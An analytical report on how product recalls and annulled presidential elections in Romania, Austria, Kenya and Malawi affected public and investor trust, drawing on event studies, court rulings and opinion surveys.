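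The excess loss could reflect investors' expectation that a damaged reputation will keep customers away. But investors may also expect lawsuits or stricter rules, as the drug companies' shareholders apparently did after the Tylenol poisonings.

Chen, Ganesan and Liu (2009) compared proactive and passive recall strategies in *Does a Firm's Product-Recall Strategy Affect Its Financial Value?*, using CPSC recalls from 1996 to 2007. Share prices fell more after proactive recalls than after passive ones, though the researchers had expected investors to reward companies that acted early. They argue that investors take an early recall as a sign that the company expects heavy losses, since it would otherwise have waited. In China, by contrast, investors have punished passive recalls more.

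Customers seem to prefer companies that act early. A consumer study described by Food Safety Magazine found that customers' willingness to buy from a brand recovers more if the brand recalls a product voluntarily, although the benefit was smaller for online brands. *Recall Campaign Timing* (Kumar, Steven and Guntuka, 2025) examined American car recalls from 2010 to 2015 and found that the first company in its sector to recall had a sales advantage. It also found that companies suffered when owners waited a long time between the report of a defect and the news that a repair was available.

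These results conflict less than they appear to, because the same recall announcement can be good news for customers and bad news for investors. Customers want to know whether the product is safe and whether they can rely on the company to tell them. Investors want to know how much money the company will lose, and they learn from the recall that it will lose some.

The measured loss also depends on which days the study covers. In an invented example, one company finds a fault and immediately recalls the product, before the public has heard of any problem, and its shares fall by 3%. Another company waits, and its shares fall by 2% when newspapers report injuries and by another 2% when it announces a recall. An event study covering only the days around each recall would show a loss of 3% for the prompt company and 2% for the slow one, although the slow one lost more in total.

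Companies may also act early mainly when they know a fault is serious, and severity matters to investors. Qi and Bovay (2026), in *New Evidence on the Effects of Food Safety Recalls on Stock Prices*, studied the most serious class of US meat and poultry recalls from 2014 to 2024. Shares fell 1.49% on average, but 2.47% after large recalls and 4.0% after recalls for contamination. Small recalls and recalls for labelling errors brought no significant loss.

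Investors appear to come to share the customers' view over time. The Marketing Science Institute's *Long-term Effects of Product Recalls on Firm Value* summarises an analysis of 280 recalls, in which voluntary action and efforts to make amends were best for the company's value in the long run. A manager who judges an early recall by that week's share price is therefore probably judging it too soon.

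Customer goodwill and apologies do not always limit the damage from a recall. *Product Recalls and the Moderating Role of Brand Commitment* (2014) combined a laboratory experiment with an event study and found that committed customers reacted less badly to mild recalls than other customers did, but worse to severe ones. In the study by Borah and Tellis, advertisements apologising for a recall harmed the company and its rivals, perhaps because they reminded people of the problem. Johnson & Johnson also advertised after the Tylenol poisonings, but by then it had a new bottle to show customers.

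### Notices that people ignore

Recalls can also fail because too few people respond. Regulators measure the response with a correction or completion rate, the share of recalled items that have been repaired, replaced, refunded or otherwise dealt with.

For household goods, the rate depends heavily on which items are counted. CPSC's *Recall Effectiveness Workshop Report* (2018) gives an overall rate of 65% for 865 closed cases, but this includes goods that makers and shops still had in stock, which are easy to find. Far fewer of the items in people's homes come back. The charity Kids In Danger requested records for 96 recalls of children's products from 2022 and received usable ones for only 34, according to its *KID Recall Reality Report* (2024). Owners and companies had dealt with 22% of the items, WHIO-TV reported. Public Interest Network's *Too Much to Recall* (2024) cites an estimate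 of 6% to 10% for consumer products in general.

Cars do better, probably because they are expensive, dangerous and registered to an owner whom the maker can write to.

| Recalled items | Share corrected | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Household goods, 865 cases closed in 2014–16 | 65% | Includes stock held by makers and shops |
| Children's products, 2022 | 22% | Only recalls with usable records |
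| Consumer products in general | 6–10% | An estimate of items returned or discarded |
| Vehicles, 2014–18 | 60% | By the fifth quarter of the recall |
| Passenger vehicles, 2018 | 69% | By 2021 |
| Vehicles, 2025 | 50.3% | By February 2026 |

The 2014–18 figure comes from NHTSA, the 2018 figure from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), and the 2025 figure from CarPro. The figures don't form a trend, because owners had different amounts of time to respond. NHTSA also warns against comparing recalls, since a shortage of parts can delay repairs that owners want.

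A low rate doesn't prove that people ignored the notice. GAO points out that people may throw a cheap product away, which the regulator's measure misses. In a study of 32 recalls, the CPSC found that about a quarter of the people thought to be using the product had contacted the company, and it thought the official rates probably understated how well the notices worked. Some owners never hear of the recall, or decide that the refund isn't worth the trouble. Public Interest Network found 87 recalls, more than half of those offering refunds, in which customers had to do something inconvenient, such as ask for a shipping label or take a dangerous product back to the shop.

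Recall notices can frighten people away from safe products without getting the dangerous ones out of their homes. Two-thirds of shoppers avoid a whole category of food after a recall, while most owners of a recalled toy do nothing, because sending back a ten-dollar toy takes more effort than avoiding eggs for a few weeks.

It is less certain that frequent notices make people stop paying attention. The FDA published 26 food recall notices in August 2026, compared with 18 in August 2025, and the share of adults who believed that recalls protect the public fell from 85% to 80% in a year. Melanie Nuce-Hilton of GS1 US fears that if shoppers can't tell which notices are urgent, eventually none will seem urgent. This is plausible, but the survey found more people avoiding food than the year before, which suggests they were still paying attention. The repair rate for cars recalled in 2025 was also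 high, even though recalls covered more than 28 million vehicles that year.

A better argument against vague wording comes from Astvansh, Antia and Tellis (2024), who list five terms the FDA uses for similar actions, including "correction", "market withdrawal" and "stock recovery", and argue that so many names make people pay less attention. Software adds to the confusion, because a "recall" may be an update the owner never notices.

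An AI company that runs a model on its own servers can correct it for everyone at once, as Cruise did with its cars. But it still depends on customers to deal with any work the faulty model has already done. A company that discovers its model has been writing insecure code, for example, can repair the model overnight, but the code stays in customers' products until they read the notice and check for it.

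## Romania's annulled presidential election, 2024

On 6 December 2024, Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the presidential election two days before the runoff. The 9.4 million Romanians who had voted in the first round had to vote again five months later, and the candidate who had won that round was no longer on the ballot.

In annulling the election, the court objected to one candidate's opaque use of social media algorithms and artificial intelligence and to his undeclared spending. Ragone (2026), in *Preliminary Observations on the Romanian Constitutional Court’s Annulment of the First Round*, quotes the ruling's "ultimate aim of restoring citizens' trust" in public authorities and elections.

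### From the first round to the rerun

Călin Georgescu was an independent who opposed NATO and had praised Romania's wartime fascist leaders. *Before and After Georgescu* (Bárdos, 2026) reports that the last polls put him fifth, with about 7% to 11%. He came first with 22.94% of the vote. Elena Lasconi, who also ran against the political establishment, came second with 19.18%, 2,740 votes ahead of the prime minister, Marcel Ciolacu. Most of the 2024 dates below come from the European Court of Human Rights' *Călin Georgescu against Romania* (2025).

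| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 24 November 2024 | Georgescu and Lasconi qualified for the runoff |
| 28 November | The national defence council announced that it had seen signs of attempts to influence the election |
| 2 December | The Constitutional Court validated the first round after a recount |
| 4 December | President Klaus Iohannis declassified the council's intelligence documents |
| 6 December | The court annulled the whole election |
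| March 2025 | The electoral bureau barred Georgescu from the rerun |
| 4 May | The nationalist George Simion won the new first round |
| 18 May | Nicușor Dan, the mayor of Bucharest, beat Simion in the runoff |

The recount arose from a losing candidate's suspicion that officials had credited Lasconi with another candidate's votes, not from concerns about social media. It did not change the candidates' order. The defence council's announcement was public by then, but the court did not ask for the classified documents, as Verfassungsblog's *The Second Round that Wasn’t* (2024) points out. On the evening of 5 December, the court said it would consider new complaints only after the runoff. The next day, with Romanians abroad already voting, the judges took up the case on their own initiative and unanimously annulled the entire election.

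The electoral bureau cited violations of electoral law when it excluded Georgescu. Protesters used Molotov cocktails outside the Constitutional Court, and several members of the security forces were hurt, according to International IDEA's *Presidential Elections, 4 and 18 May 2025*. Ernst's *Romanian court questions 2024 presidential election annulment* describes an April ruling against the annulment by an appeal court in Ploiești. The ruling did not last because the court had no jurisdiction.

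Simion congratulated Dan after losing the runoff. Two days later he asked the Constitutional Court to annul this election too, alleging interference by France and Moldova. The judges unanimously refused, and Simion accused them of "continuing the coup" (Marica (2025), in *Romania’s Constitutional Court rejects George Simion’s request to annul presidential election*). The court's earlier annulment had given him a recent precedent, though he might have tried this without one.

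### What the court had in front of it

The declassified documents came from the intelligence services, the interior ministry and the state's telecommunications service. According to the Polish research institute PISM (2024), Georgescu had received more than €1 million in donations but declared no spending. About 25,000 paid accounts and more than 100 influencers had worked for him on TikTok. The documents also described about 85,000 cyberattacks on the election's computer systems, none of them successful.

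The attackers had therefore not changed the count. The court objected to how Georgescu had won his votes. Dobrescu (2025), in *Annulment of the electoral process*, summarises the court's reasoning. Georgescu's promotional material lacked the labels that Romanian law requires on election advertising, so voters could not tell that it was advertising. The platforms had given him unfair exposure at the expense of his rivals. His declared budget of zero contradicted the intelligence documents, and the judges considered it common knowledge that campaigns cost money.

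The complaint about money is the most convincing, because somebody must have paid for a campaign of that size. But a candidate who broke the rules by filing a false declaration might still have won if he had followed them. Ragone describes one approach to electoral law under which a court annuls an election only if the violations changed the result, and another under which severe violations are enough. The Romanian judges effectively took the second approach, since they did not try to show how many votes the campaign had gained.

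The published evidence of Russian involvement was weaker. The interior ministry saw similarities with earlier campaigns in Ukraine. On the day of the annulment, *Likely Kremlin-Backed Election Interference Against Romania Threatens Bucharest's Continued Support for Ukraine* (Harward, 2024) described Russian interference as likely. Later that month, the New York Times reported that the documents contained no evidence of a Russian role, only comparisons and a reminder that Russia had interfered elsewhere (quoted in a reader's comment on Verfassungsblog). Similar methods are a reason to suspect Russia, but they do not prove its involvement, because anyone can buy TikTok accounts.

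Georgescu complained to the European Court of Human Rights, which rejected his application in February 2025 without deciding whether the evidence was good enough. The right to free elections that he invoked covers elections to a legislature, and the Romanian president is not part of one.

### What investigators have found since

The case for foreign interference became much stronger in September 2025, when Romania's General Prosecutor's office published its findings. According to the Green European Journal's summary of those findings, a Russian-linked network had operated through advertising companies such as AdNow and MGID, using more than 2,000 Facebook pages, AI-generated content and copies of real news sites. The network first spread anti-government material to find a receptive audience, then promoted Georgescu to that audience as the election approached.

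The prosecutors did not establish how many votes this changed, or whether Georgescu would have missed the runoff without it. Both would be hard to work out even with complete data, because a message may reach people who already agree with it, and the people most likely to see pro-Georgescu content were those the network had identified as discontented.

It is also unclear who paid for all of the online promotion. Romania's domestic intelligence service had mentioned unknown third parties. According to the same New York Times article, an investigative news outlet found that a centrist party, possibly trying to take votes from another far-right candidate, had initially paid for a TikTok campaign that ended up helping Georgescu. This doesn't rule out Russian help, since two groups could have promoted him for different reasons. In April 2026, Georgescu was also under investigation over an alleged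 coup attempt by a mercenary, according to Romania Insider's *Head of Romanian Constitutional Court explains decision to annul 2024 presidential elections* (2026), but that case concerns his conduct more than his campaign's funding.

Dan had promised a full public explanation but kept postponing it. In September 2025 he said he did not yet have "a clear picture" (Romania Insider, *President says not much clarity on Romania's cancelled presidential elections yet*, 2025). He later promised a report within two to three months, though he told Le Monde that Russian interference was easier to recognise than to prove (Romania Insider, *Romanian president promises report on 2024 cancelled elections*). By August 2026, the planned report had grown to cover two decades of Russian hostile activity (Popescu and Vochin, *Surpriză de la Nicușor Dan*, 2026). He had still not published it in mid-September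 (Ionescu, *Nicușor Dan spune de ce nu a publicat încă raportul*, 2026).

His opponents did not wait for him. In July 2026, prosecutors opened a criminal case after 600 complaints about the annulment, without naming a suspect (Marin, 2026, *Parchetul General confirmă că a deschis un dosar penal*). On 23 November, Simion's party, the Alliance for the Union of Romanians (AUR), presented its own report, with accusations against the court, the intelligence services and the European Commission. The report is 432 pages long (Coșlea, 2026, *Replica lui Nicușor Dan la raportul AUR privind anularea alegerilor prezidențiale*), and its title translates as "How the vote of 9.4 million citizens was annulled" (Rachieru, 2026, *Ce cuprinde raportul AUR despre anularea alegerilor prezidențiale din 2024*).

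Four days later, Dan said that the court had annulled the election because of the campaign's opaque financing and promotion and its abuse of social media, not because of Russian influence (Nitu, *Nicușor Dan, despre anularea alegerilor prezidențiale*, 2026). He clarified the same day that he meant only the legal grounds, and that Russia may still have tried to manipulate the vote (ACTMedia, *Decision to annul elections was not based directly on Russian interference*, 2026).

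Dan was right about the law. A court can object to hidden money without knowing whose it was, and the European Court's summary of the ruling doesn't mention Russia. But International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that studies democracy, had written that the Romanian court "concluded that Russian actors had meddled". If specialists had this impression, many voters probably did too. To them, Dan's first statement could easily have sounded like an admission that the original reason for the annulment was false.

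### What Romanians thought

*Two in three Romanians believe scrapping presidential elections was a bad decision* (Romania Insider, 2025) covers a telephone survey of 964 people that the pollster IRES conducted from 17 to 20 December 2024. In the survey, 62% called the annulment a bad decision and 35% a good one. 48% said they would have voted for Georgescu in the cancelled runoff, and 29% for Lasconi.

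Georgescu's supporters can't account for the whole majority that called the decision bad. Even if everyone who wanted to vote for him called it bad, another 14% of respondents did too. Lasconi had also condemned the ruling as illegal, although it stopped a rival who might well have beaten her.

IRES asked whether the decision was good or bad, not whether it had changed anyone's trust in the court or in elections. Someone who already thought politicians controlled the judges could have called the decision bad without trusting the court any less than before. Some people may also have chosen Georgescu because they were angry about the annulment, so his 48% may not reflect his support on 5 December.

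Measuring the ruling's effect on trust would require regular polls from before and after it. No published series appears to cover trust in the Constitutional Court or in elections across that period. The closest figures come from the pollster INSCOP and start in July 2025, seven months after the ruling. By January 2026, trust in the presidency had fallen from nearly 35% to around 28%, and trust in parliament from 14.5% to just under 12%.

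Between those two polls, the government raised value-added tax from 19% to 21% in August 2025, and property and vehicle taxes rose by up to 70% in January 2026, according to *The Growing Success of Right-Wing Populists Is Exposing Democratic Deficits in Romania*, published by the German political foundation KAS. Dan had also disappointed people who expected a break with the old parties. Anger over the annulment may account for some of the lost trust, but the tax rises and disappointment with Dan are enough to explain a fall of this size.

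Trust was already extremely low before Georgescu became famous. In 2023, only 9% of Romanians expressed any satisfaction with their government's performance, and only a quarter of respondents thought the 2020 parliamentary election had been free and fair. Both figures appear in International IDEA's *Despite court rulings, Romania still risks seeing an extremist as president* (2025), an interview with the political scientist Claudiu Tufiș. KAS traces this distrust to the communist secret police, whose files stayed closed for more than a decade after 1989, and to austerity after the 2008 financial crisis.

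Trust in parliament was already so low that it could not fall far, which makes the damage harder to measure. Low trust also affected how people interpreted the ruling. Americans who distrusted the CDC mostly took its vaccine pause as bad news, and Romanians who already thought elections were rigged had little reason to believe that judges had cancelled one to protect them. The annulment may have confirmed distrust more often than it created it.

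Tufiș also saw a division among supporters of democracy. Some thought the court had weakened democracy, while others, apparently the larger group, accepted an undemocratic decision because they feared a Georgescu presidency more. This is one academic's impression, not a poll, but it suggests that the ruling reduced support for the court among people who might otherwise have defended it.

### Turnout and the nationalist vote

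The rerun gave Romanians a chance to show whether they had given up on elections.

| | 2019 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turnout, first round | 51.18% | 52.56% | 53.21% |
| Turnout, runoff | 54.86% | Cancelled | 64.72% |
| Leading nationalist, first round | – | 22.94% (Georgescu) | 40.96% (Simion) |
| Leading nationalist, runoff | – | Cancelled | 46.40% (Simion) |

Turnout rose slightly in the first round of the rerun, which suggests that the annulment did not convince large numbers of people that voting was pointless. But anger also brings people to the polls, so some voters may have stayed at home in disgust while others turned out to punish the government.

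The high turnout in the runoff had other likely causes. The race was expected to be close, and the two candidates disagreed sharply about Ukraine and the European Union. Fear of Russian influence also motivated some of Simion's opponents, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Romania Avoids Far-Right Pivot as Pro-Europeans Win Presidential Ballot*. Romanians abroad cast about 1.64 million votes, roughly twice as many as in the annulled round. Among those in Germany, 68% chose Simion, while those in Moldova overwhelmingly chose Dan, so the ruling can't have pushed all voters abroad toward the same candidate.

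Georgescu and Simion together won about 37% of the vote in the first round in November 2024, with Simion taking almost 14%. In the first round in May 2025, with Georgescu out of the race, Simion won 41%. On that comparison the nationalist vote rose by about four points, though it seems to have risen by 18 if Simion's November votes are left out. The four-point gain could be due to the annulment, to Georgescu's exclusion, or to five more months of an unpopular government.

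The nationalists may have done worse in the runoff than they would have in December. Among people in the IRES poll who named a candidate, Georgescu led Lasconi by about 62% to 38%, while Simion got 46.4% of the vote against Dan. But the candidates were different, and comparing a poll with an election is risky, particularly in Romania, where the last survey before the May first round gave Simion only about 30%.

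Support for AUR has grown since the annulment. The party won 91 of 464 parliamentary seats in December 2024, about a fifth, and had 38% in an INSCOP poll in the autumn of 2025. *Romania constitutional court annuls presidential election* (2024), published by the Warsaw research institute OSW within days of the ruling, predicted that the annulment would strengthen the radical right. That forecast came true, though the tax rises and the Social Democrats' loss of voters to AUR would probably have raised AUR's support anyway. AUR also seems to have absorbed supporters of smaller nationalist parties, since far-right parties together had already won about a third of the seats in 2024.

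The annulment did not discredit Georgescu, whose campaign the court had condemned. In January 2026, the pollster CURS found him the most trusted politician in the country, at 36%, ahead of Simion at 32% and Dan at 31%.

### Whether the court should have acted differently

Bădulescu and Colfer defend the court in *Romania’s 2024–2025 Presidential Election Crisis and Its Aftermath*. They argue that Romania's institutions acted decisively to keep a foreign-manipulated candidate out of the presidency, although they accept that annulling an election is extreme. The court could not have waited for certainty. Dan has said that proving Russian interference can take three to five years, about as long as a presidential term. A second election costs money and requires patience, but it also returns the decision to the voters.

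In an interview covered by Romania Insider, the court's president, Simina Tănăsescu, responded to the complaint that the judges acted too late. She said that they could not have established the violation of voters' rights any earlier, and that some questions about campaign financing come up only when the court validates the election as a whole. This explains why the judges didn't stop the campaign in October, but not why they validated the first round on 2 December, four days after the defence council's warning, without asking to see the council's evidence.

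That omission made the reversal look worse than it needed to. If the judges had read the documents first, they could have made one decision before anyone had voted in the runoff and had several more days to explain it. Instead, they contradicted themselves within four days. In *Why Romania Just Canceled Its Presidential Election*, Anghel (2024) believes that the court kept the government from falling under Russian influence, but that a decision so sudden and opaque could do serious harm. She calls the outcome a "win-win for the Kremlin", because either its candidate would win or Romanians would distrust their elections.

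Legal scholars have criticised the procedure more than the aim. Ragone finds the evidence debatable and the reasoning poor. Roghină (2025), in *The Annulment of the 2024 Romanian Presidential Election*, considers the annulment a legitimate defence of democracy, but one weakened by brief reasoning and a lack of procedural safeguards. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, regards annulment as a last resort.

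Romania had milder options, at least in theory. Stefan Hofmann, who heads the KAS office there, told the Green European Journal that the authorities could have disqualified Georgescu and held the runoff without him. Ciolacu, the prime minister, had finished third and would presumably have taken his place. Many voters would have found that at least as suspicious as a new election. Tufiș would have preferred ordinary legal proceedings before the election, under the laws against supporting fascist groups. This seems the better option, but it was no longer available in December.

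Romania could also have let the runoff go ahead after publishing the evidence. Poland's government warned of an unprecedented Russian attempt to influence its 2025 presidential election, which took place as planned. But the warning came before the vote, so people could take it into account. Romanians would have had four days between the release of the documents and the runoff, and only two if they voted abroad.

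Letting the election go ahead would also have damaged some people's trust. If the IRES poll was roughly right, Georgescu would have become president. The state's own documents had described a hidden campaign on his behalf, so the 35% who approved of the annulment, and probably others, would have had good reason to distrust the result and to ask why the court had done nothing.

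## Annulled elections in Austria, Kenya and Malawi

Romania's judges took up the 2024 election on their own initiative and objected mainly to one candidate's campaign. Courts in Austria, Kenya and Malawi had earlier annulled presidential elections because of how officials had handled the votes, each time after the losing side complained. The same candidate won Austria's rerun by a larger margin, Malawi's rerun brought in a new president, and the opposition boycotted Kenya's.

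| | Austria, 2016 | Kenya, 2017 | Malawi, 2019–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared winner's lead | 30,863 votes (0.7 points) | 1.4 million votes (about 10 points) | 3.2 points |
| Time to the ruling | Under four weeks from the challenge | 14 days from the challenge | Eight months from the result |
| Court's reasons | Main reasons the same day | 19 days later | With the ruling |
| Turnout, first vote and rerun | 72.7%, then 74.2% | Nearly 80%, then under 40% | 74%, then 65% |
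| Winner of the rerun | The same man, with 53.8% | The same man, with 98% | The main challenger, with 59% |

### Austria: postal votes and a worst case

In Austria's presidential runoff of 22 May 2016, Alexander Van der Bellen, a former leader of the Greens, narrowly beat Norbert Hofer of the far-right Freedom Party, which challenged the result. Boards with members nominated by the parties must open and count postal votes together, so that the parties can watch each other. The Constitutional Court's *Runoff Election of the Federal President must be repeated* (2016) lists 14 districts where officials had broken the rules for postal votes. In one of them, Reutte, staff had set aside 112 ballots as invalid, and these were not in the room when the board met, so its members could not easily check them.

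The official records described the count differently, so the Austrian Constitutional Court (2016) heard testimony from about 90 witnesses in public. The judges acknowledged in the full judgment, *W I 6/2016* (Austrian Constitutional Court, 2016), that none of the witnesses had noticed any sign of manipulation, but they annulled the runoff anyway. Under case law dating from 1927, a challenger has to prove only that officials broke a rule meant to prevent fraud and that the breach affected enough votes to have possibly changed the result.

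The judges took the 77,769 postal votes from 11 of the districts and assumed that every one might really have been for Hofer, in which case he would have won by 53,738 votes. This was very unlikely. For Hofer to have been the true winner, more than 15,000 of the 41,311 votes counted for Van der Bellen in those districts would have had to be Hofer votes that somebody had secretly switched. Van der Bellen's side objected that such a shift defied statistics and experience. The court replied that individuals can almost never prove a specific fraud, and that the rules also exist to protect voters from the state.

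The court also objected to the interior ministry's decades-old practice of giving partial results to media and research institutes from about 1pm on election day. The recipients promised not to publish them before the polls closed at 5pm, but results leaked onto social media, and hours before closing time the Austrian Press Agency sent out a report that Hofer would probably win.

Van der Bellen's side proposed repeating only the postal vote in the affected districts. The judges rejected this because Austrians with a postal ballot can also use it in person at a polling station elsewhere. Somebody from Linz who had voted in Salzburg in May could have voted again in a rerun held only in Linz, and both votes would have counted. The voting system was therefore part of the reason for the drastic response.

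Gerhart Holzinger, the court's president, announced the decision on live television. He said it had "no winner and no loser" and that its only aim was to strengthen trust in the rule of law and democracy (Sturdee and Schwab, in *Austrian far-right gets election defeat annulled*). The authorities then had to postpone the rerun from October to December because the glue on the new postal-vote envelopes did not hold. Even so, turnout rose slightly, Van der Bellen won by a much wider margin and nobody challenged the result (Austrian Constitutional Court, *VfGH-Bilanz 2016*, 2016).

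In that year-end statement, Holzinger defended the annulment by arguing that if the court had confirmed the election, nobody would in future have felt bound by the rules against manipulation. His argument is reasonable, but the calm afterwards was also partly due to luck. Hofer's voters got the new election they had asked for, and Van der Bellen's voters still got their president. A narrow win for Hofer in December would have put the court's reputation at much greater risk, because Van der Bellen's voters would have lost the presidency over breaches that apparently hadn't changed a single vote.

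### Kenya: a result that nobody could check

On 11 August 2017, Kenya's electoral commission declared that President Uhuru Kenyatta had won re-election with 8.2 million votes to Raila Odinga's 6.8 million. Odinga challenged the result in the Supreme Court a week later, according to hbriefs' *Raila Amolo Odinga & Ors v Independent Electoral and Boundaries Commission*. On 1 September the judges annulled the election by four votes to two and ordered a new one within 60 days. Their order, the Supreme Court of Kenya's *Odinga & another v Independent Electoral and Boundaries Commission & 2 others* (2017), contains their findings but not their reasons, which they said they had not had time to write. They delivered their reasons on 20 September (Nation's *Key points in Supreme Court presidential petition judgement* (2017)).

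Officials at each of about 40,800 polling stations had to write the count on a form and send a scan of it to the national tallying centre. Anyone could then have compared the local counts with the national total. But the commission declared a winner before it had received all the scans. Odinga's side claimed that results from more than 10,000 stations were still missing. In the full judgment, *Presidential Petition No. 1 of 2017* (2017), the majority of the Supreme Court of Kenya asked why forms carried by hand would have arrived before the scans.

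The commission then made things worse by refusing to comply with the most important parts of a court order to open its servers and access records to inspection. The judges held the refusal against it and accepted that one of three things had happened: somebody had broken into the system, officials had interfered with the data, or the commission had bungled the transmission and couldn't verify the results. Without the records, they could not tell which of these very different accusations was true. Cruise's silence about its car dragging a pedestrian had a similar effect on regulators in 2023.

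The court's registrar also supervised a check of the paper forms. Of the 291 forms that summarised constituency results, 56 had no watermark, 31 had no serial number and five lacked the returning officer's signature. About 459,000 more votes were cast for president than for county governors, and the commission gave no satisfactory explanation. But Kenyatta's lead was three times that gap, so he would still have been ahead even if all the extra votes had been fakes in his favour.

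The majority read Kenyan law to mean that a substantial breach of the constitution's principles for elections is enough to void one, whatever the effect on the result, so it did not have to show that Odinga had really won. It required stronger proof than an ordinary civil case does, but less than a criminal one. The dissenting judges answered that nobody had seriously disputed the counts at the polling stations, so a fault in sending the numbers should not cancel what voters had decided there. Both positions are defensible, because the ruling protected people's ability to check the result but voided a result that may well have been right.

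Odinga withdrew two weeks before the rerun, complaining that the commission had not made the changes he demanded. One commissioner resigned and fled to the United States, and the chairman said he could not guarantee a credible election. Turnout on 26 October was less than half the August figure. Protests prevented voting in parts of western Kenya, and people died in clashes with the police. The court upheld Kenyatta's second victory on 20 November, again giving its decision before its reasons (Supreme Court of Kenya, *Harun Mwau vs IEBC and 3 others*, 2017).

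### Malawi: correction fluid and six months of hearings

In May 2019, Malawi's electoral commission declared President Peter Mutharika the winner with 38.57% of the vote. Lazarus Chakwera had 35.41% and Saulos Chilima 20.24%, and both challenged the result in court. Malawians could follow the six months of hearings live on radio and online. On 3 February 2020, the judges unanimously annulled the election in a 500-page ruling that drew on the Kenyan precedent, according to The EastAfrican's *Malawi judges rely on Kenyan case to nullify presidential poll*.

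Election staff had altered many of the results sheets by writing over the figures or covering them with Tipp-Ex correction fluid. MalawiLII's *Electoral offences and penalties*, a summary on the country's legal information website, also mentions duplicate sheets. The judges applied the ordinary civil standard of proof, the balance of probabilities, but still found claims of bribery and intimidation unproven, according to AfricanLII's *Inescapable conclusion Malawi polls fatally flawed say ConCourt judges* (2020). Tipp-Ex on a results sheet was much easier for the public to understand than a missing server log.

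Because the procedure was slow, Mutharika governed for about 13 months after an election that the court later declared invalid, and large crowds protested against the commission during that time. On 8 May 2020, the Supreme Court of Appeal rejected an appeal by Mutharika and the commission.

Both courts also ruled that a president needs more than half of the valid votes, whereas Mutharika had won with a plurality (Chunga 2020, *Malawians' voting intentions point to a closely contested presidential election*). Chilima became Chakwera's running mate for the rerun on 23 June, and they defeated Mutharika. Even in the disputed 2019 count, the two had won almost 56% of the vote combined. Their alliance is enough to explain the change of president, so the rerun doesn't prove that Mutharika had lost in 2019.

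Turnout fell by about ten points. Malawians were voting during the pandemic, and unlike in 2019 they were not also electing members of parliament, so the fall is weak evidence that they had lost faith in voting.

### What surveys found

Malawi has the most useful survey evidence. Afrobarometer, a research network that polls people across Africa, interviewed 1,200 Malawians face to face in November and December 2019, a few weeks before the ruling. *Malawians see declining quality of elections* (Chunga, 2020) reports that 34% trusted the electoral commission somewhat or a lot, compared with 57% in 2014 and 33% in 2017. Most of the loss therefore came after the disputed 2014 election and by 2017, years before a court annulled an election.

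The ruling can't have shocked many Malawians, because it confirmed what most of them already believed. In the same survey, 73% called the 2019 election worse than earlier ones, as did half of the supporters of Mutharika's own party. In Austria, by contrast, the hearings uncovered breaches that the official records had hidden. Many Austrians probably first learned from the case that something was wrong with how officials counted postal votes.

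Trust in Malawi's courts rose from 59% in 2017 to 68% in late 2019. *Most Malawians see legal challenge to election results as justified* (Kayuni, 2020) found that people who had never heard of the case trusted the courts just as much as those who had, so the broadcast hearings may not explain the rise.

Afrobarometer interviewed another 1,200 people from 14 to 24 February 2022, two years after the ruling (Afrobarometer's *Malawi Round 9 summary of results* (2022)). In the raw counts in the World Bank's *Q37i. Trust courts of law*, trust in the courts was about 62%, six points lower than in 2019. The counts are not weighted to match the population, so the fall is a rough estimate, and it barely exceeds the usual sampling error. The next survey, in August 2024, found trust in the courts stable (Afrobarometer's *Majority of Malawians trust the courts but prefer traditional leaders*).

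Under the gloomier headline *Erosion of trust*, the Malawian newspaper The Nation compared 81% trust in 2012 with 63% in an Afrobarometer survey under Chakwera's government. The annulment can't have caused that decline, because trust had already dropped to 59% by 2017.

The courts seem to have gained no lasting trust from a decision many people had wanted. Perhaps some Malawians came to trust them more and others less, as also happened with reactions to the Johnson & Johnson vaccine pause. In 2019, 79% of the supporters of Mutharika's party thought the courts were neutral, compared with 62% of the supporters of Chakwera's, so the side that was about to lose the case started with more trust in the courts. Two years of pandemic and economic trouble could also have cancelled out a gain.

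Afrobarometer's nearest surveys in Kenya date from 2016 and 2019. The annulment, the boycott, the deaths, and the 2018 public reconciliation between Kenyatta and Odinga all happened between them, so comparing trust in the two surveys could not isolate the annulment's effect. Low trust in the Kenyan commission would not be unusual either. *Africans want elections but don't trust electoral management bodies* (Malephane, Appiah and Sunderland, 2026) describes the same distrust across the continent.

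No survey appears to have tracked trust in Austria's Constitutional Court or its election authorities through 2016. The slightly higher turnout in December makes a collapse of confidence unlikely, but a close race between two such different candidates would have drawn voters anyway.

The annulments may also have reduced trust in foreign election observers. Daily Maverick (2025) argues that the European Union damaged trust by endorsing Malawi's 2019 result too early, and notes that the EU had also assessed Kenya's annulled vote positively in a preliminary report. One of the dissenting Kenyan judges cited the observers' praise as a reason to uphold the result. If observers approve of an election and a court then finds it seriously flawed, people have good reason to discount the observers' next report.

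### Why Kenya's rerun went wrong

Kenya's court was the slowest of the three to explain its ruling, but the delay probably doesn't account for its bad rerun. The court published its reasons five weeks before the vote, and Odinga, who boycotted it, had won the case and didn't dispute the judges' reasoning. Kenyatta took part even though he disputed the reasoning and called the judges crooks. Clear reasons on the first day might have spared the judges some abuse, but they would probably not have brought Odinga's voters to the polls.

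Reform of the electoral body fits the outcomes better. In Kenya, largely the same commission that had defied the court ran the second election. Malawi's commissioners also refused to resign at first. Their chairperson, Jane Ansah, said she would resign only if the appeal court found fault with them (Nyasa Times' *Chatham House official says Malawi overturning Tippex elections is quite significant*). She resigned in May 2020, after that court's decision, and new commissioners took over shortly before the second election.

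Austria kept its election authorities and only made them follow the rules, so replacing people isn't always necessary. The Austrian court had said exactly what officials did wrong, and party representatives could watch them follow the rules the next time. In Kenya, nobody had found out what happened on the servers, so it was much harder for the commission to show that it had fixed anything.

Odinga had lost by 1.4 million votes in August and could easily have lost again, so he may also have withdrawn to avoid a second defeat. If that was his real reason, reforming the commission would have removed his stated objection but might not have changed his decision.

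Acceptance by the losing side is harder to test, because it is almost part of the outcome. The losing side can also mean the side that lost in court or the side that lost the rerun. In Kenya, Kenyatta lost the case and complied, while Odinga won it, rejected the rerun and had himself sworn in as "the people's president" in January 2018. In Malawi, Mutharika lost the case, the appeal and the rerun. He complained about all three but left office, and he won the presidency back in an ordinary election in September 2025. In Austria, Hofer accepted his defeat in December 2016. The acceptance that mattered most was therefore the opposition's willingness to take part again, which depended on what it thought of the people who would count the votes.

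Three cases are far too few to establish any of this. Kenya also differed from the other two in having the widest original margin, two published dissents, the shortest deadline for a rerun and a recent history of mass killing after an election, in 2007–08. Each of these could plausibly explain the boycott or the violence. An irrelevant yes-or-no feature that is equally likely to be present or absent in each country has a one in four chance of setting Kenya apart from the other two. Among 16 such features, about four should therefore seem to explain what happened.

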